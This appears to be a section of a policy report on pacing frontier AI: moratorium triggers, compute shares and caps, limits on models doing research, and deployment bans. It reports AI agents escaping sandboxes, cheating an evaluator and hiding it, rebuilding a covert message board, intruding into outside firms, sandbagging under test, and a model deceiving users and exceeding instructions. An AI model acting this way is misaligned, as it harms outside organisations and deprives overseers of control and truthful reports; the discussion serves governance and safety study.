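In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop AI development under certain conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

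The policy had lost some of its detail before Anthropic dropped this commitment. Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level, including the warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level in Anthropic's policy. The company answered that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth.

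On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a change from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promised public roadmaps and risk reports in place of the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments that it found reasonable itself, but he credited it for admitting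 this openly instead of breaking the promise silently.

Kaplan's reason is a good one for a company acting alone, and coordinated pausing is meant to solve the problem behind it. But a company can rewrite its own policy whenever a trigger becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as reaching its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. It had paused some internal work on Astra in August until it could strengthen its controls. Two days after the announcement, it began releasing the model but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore used the threshold to decide on safeguards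 and access, and development continued.

Anthropic's delay of its next training run had no published trigger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic also disclosed it in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no finding that would lead to that conclusion.

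### What the trigger could measure

The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and Khan work, proposed in August 2026 that pacing should mean an "if-then" rule. If automated AI research passed a threshold that careful analysis had linked to severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and compute into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

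Concrete thresholds could also help people with different forecasts agree. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever become much faster has little to lose by accepting a limit that applies only if it does.

IFP proposes no numerical thresholds. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines with AI companies, chipmakers and outside testers. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk, rules for how closely people must supervise automated research, and a plan for moving resources while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP wants these preparations to begin now, but it does not argue that automation already justifies moving the resources. If a threshold were passed, the government would only start considering whether to move them, so the proposal is closer to an emergency plan than to a moratorium.

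The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which it defines as the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think pacing aggressively now would clearly do good, while others expect little or no benefit. All of them want to try moderate pacing immediately, so that the government and companies have some practice when they need it.

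This milestone is closely related to the danger, because research can then go much faster without more people. Its weakness as a legal trigger is that it depends on a choice no company will ever have to make. A regulator would have to estimate what a company would choose from other evidence, such as how much work stops when the AI tools fail, and the companies with the best evidence would have a reason to deny having reached the milestone.

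Pachocki would set the threshold using perplexity, which developers can record during training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI began to get solutions to open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76.

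Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2 if these are natural logarithms. He does not know what they will be, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Pachocki does not propose a limit just above that range, but one would stop developers before their models gained abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

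Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as compute, while a compute threshold misses them. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute alone. But it mostly measures the first stage of training. Pachocki concedes in his own post that reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

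Companies' scores are not directly comparable either. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they are. Measuring uncertainty per character would correct for this, but the companies would still have to agree on a set of texts that none of them had trained on.

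### How far below the danger the trigger must be

Testing a model and deciding how to respond to the result take time, and capability keeps growing during that time unless developers have already stopped. If capability doubles every *d* months and the moratorium starts *L* months after a model reaches the trigger, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during that delay. The trigger must therefore be no higher than the danger level divided by that factor.

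A common measure of capability is task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that task length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, if testing and the decision together take five months, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, before the moratorium starts. If regulators consider a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours, they would therefore have to set the trigger at about 42 hours.

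| Doubling time | Months before work stops | Growth in that time | Trigger for a danger level of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 | 1.6 times | 61 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 2.4 times | 42 hours |
| 4 months | 8, because a model passes the trigger just after a quarterly test | 4 times | 25 hours |
| 2 months | 5 | 5.7 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2, because work stops as soon as the test result arrives | 1.4 times | 71 hours |

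The seven-month row uses the doubling time that IFP gives for software engineering. The two-month row is hypothetical, but a trigger that depends on automated research has to allow for growth speeding up.

The last row shows the advantage of Alaga and Schuett's order of steps, in which developers stop first and investigate afterwards. If officials must finish investigating before anyone stops, as IFP's plan would allow, the trigger has to be much lower. A drafter can choose an early trigger followed by deliberation or a later one that works automatically, but combining a late trigger with slow deliberation gives the worst result.

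By the same calculation, a conditional moratorium becomes an immediate one if the best model is already past the trigger. With a danger level of 100 hours and the five-month lag, a best model at 30 hours would leave just under two months before the trigger, while one at 50 hours would require the moratorium to start at once. People who want to wait and people who want to stop now may therefore disagree more about where the danger level is than about principle.

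Capability rises in steps as new models arrive, rather than smoothly as the formula assumes, so one large jump could pass both the trigger and the danger level. It would help to test models partway through training and to stop any run forecast to exceed the trigger.

### When the measurements are wrong

A trigger of 42 hours would already have been hard to use in 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task in a suite, the results show only that it has passed the suite's upper limit. Testers can add harder tasks, but they have to find out how long each one takes a person, which is expensive when a task takes a week. If a rule names a particular test, there may therefore be no usable measurement when one is needed.

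Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects them to get better at noticing when people are evaluating or training them, and expects current alignment audits to become less reliable. Hidden ability would delay the moratorium. If a model performs only half as well under test as it could, regulators would have to halve the trigger again, from 42 hours to 21.

Companies could also train models to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden skills. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to do badly. These checks are promising, but a regulator should not assume they will catch every case.

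Testers may examine a different version of a model from the one people later use. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest comparing the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or having the computing provider check a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Developers also keep updating models after release, so one check is not enough.

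Someone has to interpret even a sound test, and a failed test could cost a company billions of dollars. Without being dishonest, staff who want to release a model can repeat the test with different settings, dismiss a bad result as a fluke, or decide that a dangerous skill is not dangerous enough to meet the threshold. Outside auditors have less reason to explain away a bad result, but the AI Futures Project warns that companies will also press outsiders to conclude that their models are safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Governments may also want a favourable reading if they hope to stay ahead of a rival country.

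Investors do not always punish caution. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the company announced its six-week delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. A short, voluntary delay is also only a mild test of what investors would accept.

Drafters can reduce these pressures by deciding how to interpret results before anyone runs the test. The rule should specify how many attempts a model gets, how much extra training testers may give it, and what happens if the result is unclear. Drafters can also set a date on which the moratorium begins unless an accepted test shows that models are still below the trigger. Companies that want to continue the research would then have a reason to pay for better tests.

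## Choosing how to limit capability research

In its August 2026 post on pacing, the AI Futures Project offers the US government four options for limiting capability research during a moratorium: stop all improvement of models, reserve most compute for other uses, keep new models out of AI research, or limit the risk that each company creates. It would have the government start with the simplest rule and move to harder ones as it gains experience, but adopt only one of the middle two. A separate proposal from June 2026 would cap and tax the compute companies use for research.

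### Stopping all improvement

Under the first option, companies could use their compute only to run finished models for customers (external inference) and would have to leave spare chips idle. They would keep their revenue but could not train anything new. The AI Futures Project proposes this as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far away.

An inspector has to confirm that every working chip is serving a real customer. A company could cheat by having a cooperating outside firm use its model to produce training data and then taking the data back, or by saving customer sessions to train on later. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. Companies could still stockpile data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

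A stop this complete also halts any safety research that needs the company's compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt such work but expects it to be hard to tell apart from capability research.

A full stop holds capability at whatever level it has reached, so its value depends on timing. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that preparation achieves most in a "critical window", when models are close enough to the danger for researchers to study it but are not yet dangerous. A six-month stop before then only postpones the window. Chips and algorithms also improve in the meantime, so developers may pass through the window faster, with less time to prepare.

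In Gan's hazard model, the same rapid catch-up makes an early stop worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it. The disagreement is about whether moving quickly through the dangerous levels of capability mainly shortens exposure or mainly leaves people unprepared.

The AI Futures Project says that the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The commenter expected courts to reject a novel use of emergency powers and estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another commenter pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. Congress could therefore stop capability research quickly after a disaster, but a government that wants to stop it before a disaster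 should already have a bill drafted.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The second option would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. IFP's plan would shift compute in the same direction, but through incentives.

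Inspectors would have to see how the company divides its chips among these uses. Companies already log the jobs their researchers submit. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), inspectors with access to these logs could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research. As a rough cross-check, felipecalerof suggests subtracting the compute used for inference from the total compute the company owns.

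The easiest way to evade a limit on research is to label the research as customer service. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to prevent this if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

#### A worked example

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety, and 45 percent for customers and everything else. The minimum shares would cut capability research to 5 percent of compute.

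Cutting research compute to a tenth would probably slow research by less than a factor of ten, because researchers would give up their least promising experiments first. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, it falls to √(1/10), or about 0.32, of its former value. Progress that would have taken 18 months then takes about 57.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The effective share is then 10 percent and the cut is fivefold. The table shows how much the result depends on both this spillover and the assumed link between compute and speed:

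| How speed depends on compute | Months for 18 months' progress, without spillover | With spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 0.3 | 36 | 29 |
| Square root | 57 | 40 |
| Proportional | 180 | 90 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The AI Futures Project's projections come from a forecasting model, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) warns that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses. In that model, compute for experiments increasingly limits progress once AI has taken over coding, which suggests that cutting compute would then slow progress substantially. But companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

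The shares would slow capability research and speed up safety research. Safety research would get five times as much compute and, by the same square-root rule, would go about 2.2 times as fast. The laboratory would then do about seven times as much safety research for each step in capability.

A limit set as a percentage of a company's compute loosens as the company builds data centres. If its total compute quadruples every year, 5 percent of the total after about 20 months is as much compute as 50 percent was at the start. Regulators would have to lower the percentage to keep the same effect. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the percentage based on the results. It suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with some private tests that companies would find harder to game.

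### Publication as a test of safety work

A company required to spend a quarter of its compute on safety could call its capability research safety research. Regulators would struggle to prove otherwise, because the company knows more about the work and much of it serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety compute. A company that used this compute to advance capabilities would pay for the work itself and share the benefit with all its competitors. Under this rule, inspectors could check whether the work was public without deciding what it was for.

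Full publication could make the research less useful, because companies might protect their best code by running safety experiments on simplified versions that reveal less about their real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability advance was published.

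The AI Futures Project would start with a low share of compute, such as 5 percent, which would do little harm even if companies used all of it on capabilities. The share would rise towards 25 percent once the work was advancing safety without advancing capabilities much. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations.

A company could exploit the exceptions by publishing a training method that works well only with its secret architecture, so competitors would gain little from it. Publication also helps developers whom the moratorium does not bind, such as foreign laboratories, which could read about any cheaper training method that safety researchers found.

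The AI Futures Project proposes an alternative that keeps the research private. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models. The required share would depend on that gain. This would prevent the leak, but auditors would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

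Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, argues for publishing all AI research. METR had to justify in advance what it wanted to publish in its report on the risk of losing control of AI, and the companies could redact what they told METR. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. If all research were public, outsiders could look for weaknesses themselves, and rival companies' researchers would have the skill and motive to report violations.

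The essay acknowledges that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and it says a more limited system will probably be needed. For a rule in one country, the AI Futures Project also limits publication to safety research. Publication is a good way to check that companies devote a modest share of their compute to safety, but auditors would still have to monitor the rest, where companies have more reason to cheat.

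### Caps and taxes on research compute

The June proposal would limit each company to a fixed amount of research compute per year, instead of limiting the share of its compute that goes to research. Below this cap, felipecalerof would add a tax that rises with use and spares small companies. A second cap would limit the size of any single training run.

The limits cover all research because most work on better algorithms happens outside final training runs, which used only about a tenth of one laboratory's research compute in one year, by one estimate. The limit on single runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one very large model. Regulators could raise a company's research cap if they approved its safety case for faster progress, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety work.

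In felipecalerof's view, a cap suits harms that arrive suddenly once models pass some level of capability, such as a loss of control, and a tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue. For example, if a tax triples the price of compute, a company will drop any experiment it expects to return less than three times the untaxed cost.

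That is also its main weakness against misaligned successors. As AI makes research more productive, more experiments will be worth the higher price, so the tax will slow progress less unless regulators keep raising it. Felipecalerof sees some benefit in this, because it releases progress that would otherwise build up, but admits that those willing to pay most may also create the most risk. A company close to automating its research fits that description, so regulators have to rely mainly on the cap to address this danger.

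Inspectors would have to add up every operation used for research, including failed runs and the production of synthetic data. Felipecalerof would count any computing that a company controls and that helps its research. This is harder than measuring one large training run because the work is spread over many small jobs. A company could also evade its cap by splitting into several firms, each with its own cap, unless regulators counted related firms together. It could also label research as customer service, though a very large training run is hard to disguise that way.

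A fixed cap, unlike a percentage, does not loosen when a company adds chips. But it restrains only the leading companies, so others can catch up, and all companies can still learn from published research and one another. The research cap works mainly in the medium and long term, by slowing the development of better algorithms, while the limit on single runs takes effect immediately. Felipecalerof would let the caps rise slowly throughout the critical window, to gain time when models are most useful for safety research.

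### Letting only older models do AI research

The third option restricts which models may do or assist AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei later proposed a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule slows late progress most. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model nine months old falls behind the newest by a factor of 2^(9/*d*):

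| Doubling time | How many times longer the newest model's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 4.8 |
| 2 months | 23 |

People who doubt that automated research will cause rapid acceleration would give up little by accepting the rule, because they expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Companies would probably release each model to the public before using it for their own research, which would give society time to respond.

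Inspectors would need to read what a model is doing and judge whether it counts as AI research, because the same coding assistant might repair both a billing page and training code. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. The rule could instead require a published share of compute for safety research and ban AI systems from doing safety research with any other compute.

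A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised two further problems. First, it is hard to say when training ends. A company could declare a model finished, then make it much stronger with later updates. Regulators could restart the nine-month wait after each update, but companies would then hesitate to fix a model's safety faults. Second, capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. This objection is weaker if customers can use the new model during the wait, though their use would provide little evidence about how it behaves when doing AI research.

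### Limiting each company's monthly risk

The rules so far limit the pace of research, which is only a rough substitute for limiting danger. Under the fourth option, the government would require each company to keep the risk from its work below a set level. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

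A company near a risk limit could slow down or make its work safer. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. A company might also monitor its agents more closely or put a named person in charge of withdrawing suspicious models. If staff caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a risk limit would push the company to stop using the model, whereas a compute limit would only slow the model's work. Under a risk limit, a company with a strong safety case could also go faster.

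An inspector checking such an estimate would have to see almost everything that affects the danger, including safety incidents, plans for the next training run and what the company would do if a model turned out more capable than expected. A company could evade the limit by hiding bad evidence or by persuading the assessors that it was harmless. It might also neglect research that would become useful only after several years, because the limit rewards low risk in the near term. A short-term estimate also doesn't easily include the danger that a rival steals or copies the model.

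#### What 1 percent a month adds up to

The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with three companies and a period that would last 18 months at full speed. It supposes that this regime could hold the total risk to about 40 percent, which averages roughly 1 percent per company per month. If each of *n* companies runs a risk *r* in each of *m* months, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *m*). For three companies at 1 percent for 18 months, this is 42 percent.

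The conversion works only for that length of time and number of companies:

| Companies | Months | Monthly limit for a total of 40 percent | Total risk at 1 percent a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.94% | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.57% | 60% |
| 5 | 18 | 0.57% | 60% |

A monthly cap is awkward for a rule intended to slow development, because it allows more total risk the longer development takes. The 18-month period assumes no slowing, and a company that takes 30 months is allowed a 1 percent risk in each of the extra 12. A cap on each company's risk over the whole period, about 16 percent here, would avoid this problem. The AI Futures Project also expects less risk in the early months than in the late ones, so its maximum for any one month would be higher than the average.

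Even a risk of 1 percent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash. The project still thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely hard to achieve while AI is advancing rapidly.

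#### Whether anyone could enforce the number

One objection is that these estimates are too subjective for a law. No AI takeover has happened, so assessors cannot check their forecasts against past cases. METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. They could say it begins when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, but people may dispute whether that has happened. If they instead set the threshold at a billion deaths, the government may have lost the power to act long before it is reached.

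A government could also press assessors to use the numbers to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. A limit on compute share is the same for every company, and a breach is easier to demonstrate.

The AI Futures Project concedes these points and adds that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game. It replies that the measurable alternatives do not account for how dangerous the work is, and that regulators cannot wait for a record of failures when the first one may be irreversible. It therefore treats the risk cap as the ideal and would use simpler limits until competent assessors exist. Its arguments are good reasons to have assessors produce estimates now, but weak reasons to make those estimates the only legal limit.

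One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post preferred compulsory liability insurance, and another cited a proposal for a mutual insurer, owned by the laboratories, that would enforce safety standards. Having money at stake might make insurers careful about ordinary accidents. But they would have no better data on an AI takeover, and nobody could collect on the policy after one.

### Gaining time early or late

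The AI Futures Project's main objection to fixed compute shares is that they add most of their delay early, while models are still fairly weak. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months. A rule that slowed everything to a third of its former speed would add 30 months to the first fifteen and only six to the last three. The nine-month rule instead adds most of its delay late.

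The project prefers to slow down late, when stronger AI systems can help with alignment and governance. But slowing late also means living longer with dangerous systems, and in Gan's model a month of waiting adds more hazard when the current AI system is more dangerous. Slowing late is better only if researchers can make good use of the stronger systems. Poor security is another reason to slow earlier, since the systems rivals could steal would be weaker.

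A drafter who is unsure about this could combine the age limit with a published safety share, a combination the AI Futures Project allows. The age limit would restrain automated research once it became fast, and the safety share would give researchers compute before then. The project recommends piloting a share of 5 to 20 percent immediately, because regulators and companies still have to work out what to publish and withhold.

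## Allowing research while barring deployment

A milder rule would let laboratories keep building and studying stronger systems at the same pace, but nobody could deploy one until safety researchers had shown that it was safe enough. The moratorium on heritable genome editing that scientists proposed in 2019 was similar, since it would still have let laboratories edit embryos that nobody would implant.

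Researchers learn most about a dangerous system by examining it, and if research halts, they can only guess from weaker ones. This is partly why Bostrom favors, in many cases, developing general human-level AI quickly and then delaying its deployment. During the delay, criminals could not misuse the new system and customers would not come to depend on it. A company would have a commercial reason to finish its safety work, because it could not sell the system until then. A ban on deployment would also be easy to enforce against public releases, since nobody can release a product to millions of people in secret.

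OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets a rule of this kind for the company. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. More than a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had therefore accepted that keeping a very dangerous model away from customers is not enough.

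### Public release, limited release and internal use

"Deployment" has no settled meaning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a company deploys a model as soon as its own engineers use it to write training code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with Californian and European law in mind, is narrower. It applies to models deployed outside the company and only "in some cases" to those the company uses internally.

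A ban on public release prevents most misuse by outsiders. Under a limited release, a company gives the model only to chosen customers, as OpenAI did with the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Banning limited releases too would keep the model from outsiders who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI gives these defenders a temporary advantage over attackers, and that they should have advanced models while it lasts. OpenAI sells such models, but this is still a reasonable argument for giving some defenders early access.

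Neither ban affects internal deployment, which is how a company uses one model to build the next. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Its researchers were already using the model in March, so a law against releasing it in those months would not have changed how Anthropic built the model's successor.

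A long ban on release would also widen the gap between the systems a company has and those outsiders can examine. Suppose the ban lasted a year while task length kept doubling every four months, the rate Anthropic estimated in June. By the end, the best internal model could complete tasks eight times (2^(12/4)) as long as the best public model could, and outsiders would face the whole jump at once when the ban ended. The ban would not reduce the step hazard in Gan's model, since that hazard does not depend on whether outsiders can use the new systems.

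By the time a company considers a release, it has already made many of the decisions that matter. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier decisions include which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

Even a rule that names internal deployment could miss the most important use, a model's work on its successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal deployment means that employees use the model for practical work. But the research stage includes using models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), so a model that designed its successor's training in a sandbox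 could still count as being in research. A drafter should define internal deployment by what the model does, so that it covers work on a successor wherever that work happens.

### Harm to outsiders during testing

The incidents of 2026 showed that outsiders can be exposed to an unreleased model. In July, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and says that nobody instructed them to target Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on July 21, that its models were responsible.

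A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established found that the trouble had begun in May and involved training as well as tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of its findings, agents communicated between runs that OpenAI wanted to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

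Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. That is roughly one incident for every 35,000 transcripts, so a company that ran a million such tests could expect about 28 if the rate held. The true rate depends on what the models were doing and how many incidents the search missed, but even rare failures happen regularly when agents do work in bulk.

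Meta and Google reported similar incidents, according to KTVU. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei acknowledges the Hugging Face incident did little tangible damage. Many of the incidents also happened in hacking tests, where the models were meant to attack something, so the incidents probably make ordinary research look more dangerous than it is. But testing dangerous abilities is safety work, which a bar on deployment would let continue. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that AI systems can now do so many things that it is hard to keep testing them in a controlled way. Unlike an edited embryo in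 a dish, an AI agent under test may be able to affect people outside the laboratory.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but continued the research. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

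OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for later members of the GPT-6 family. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks, which is largely how it becomes an agent. If the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra came from reinforcement learning, OpenAI can go back to the base model and train it again with better rewards. If they came partly from the base model, later versions may share them. More training could also teach a model to hide its deception better, which would improve its test scores while making it more dangerous.

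The cancellation protected customers, but such a model can put other people at risk too. The decision not to sell it did not rule out using it to write training code or grade a successor's answers, and a model that misreports what it has done and exceeds its instructions is especially unsuitable for that work. The case is also weak evidence that companies will hold back models they could profit from, because Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The company would find it harder to hold back a more deceptive model that customers could not tell from an honest one.

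### What the companies halted, and on what terms they resumed

OpenAI halted work twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had stopped some frontier training after the Hugging Face incident and moved resources to safety work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company suspended reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

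The second halt, which was broader, came after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on September 20, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The agent had been given a search task, not a hacking test. OpenAI stopped that run, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that it then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers try to break the defences. It would not resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

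That halt ended on October 1, when both reinforcement learning and internal use restarted, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The eleven days are counted from September 20, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider halt may have been shorter. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23.

OpenAI had used teams of agents to attack its own defences, and the agents found ways out of their isolated environments. The company fixed the faults, tightened its networks and barred live internet access during frontier training. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out that a route existed.

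Outsiders did not confirm that the restart was safe. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

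Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI does not expect September's halt to be its last. In November, OpenAI said the halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

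Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November to at least January, is almost the reverse of a bar on deployment, because the company put off building a stronger model while it kept selling the ones it had. It even released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. It is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. Its separate 14-day wait does temporarily bar one kind of internal deployment.

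These halts show that companies can stop training and even internal use for days or weeks when they choose to. OpenAI restarted after repairing particular security faults, which is much easier than showing that its models were aligned. The models that resumed training on October 1 may have had the same tendency to exceed their instructions as before, but they had fewer ways to do so.

### Safety cases before training

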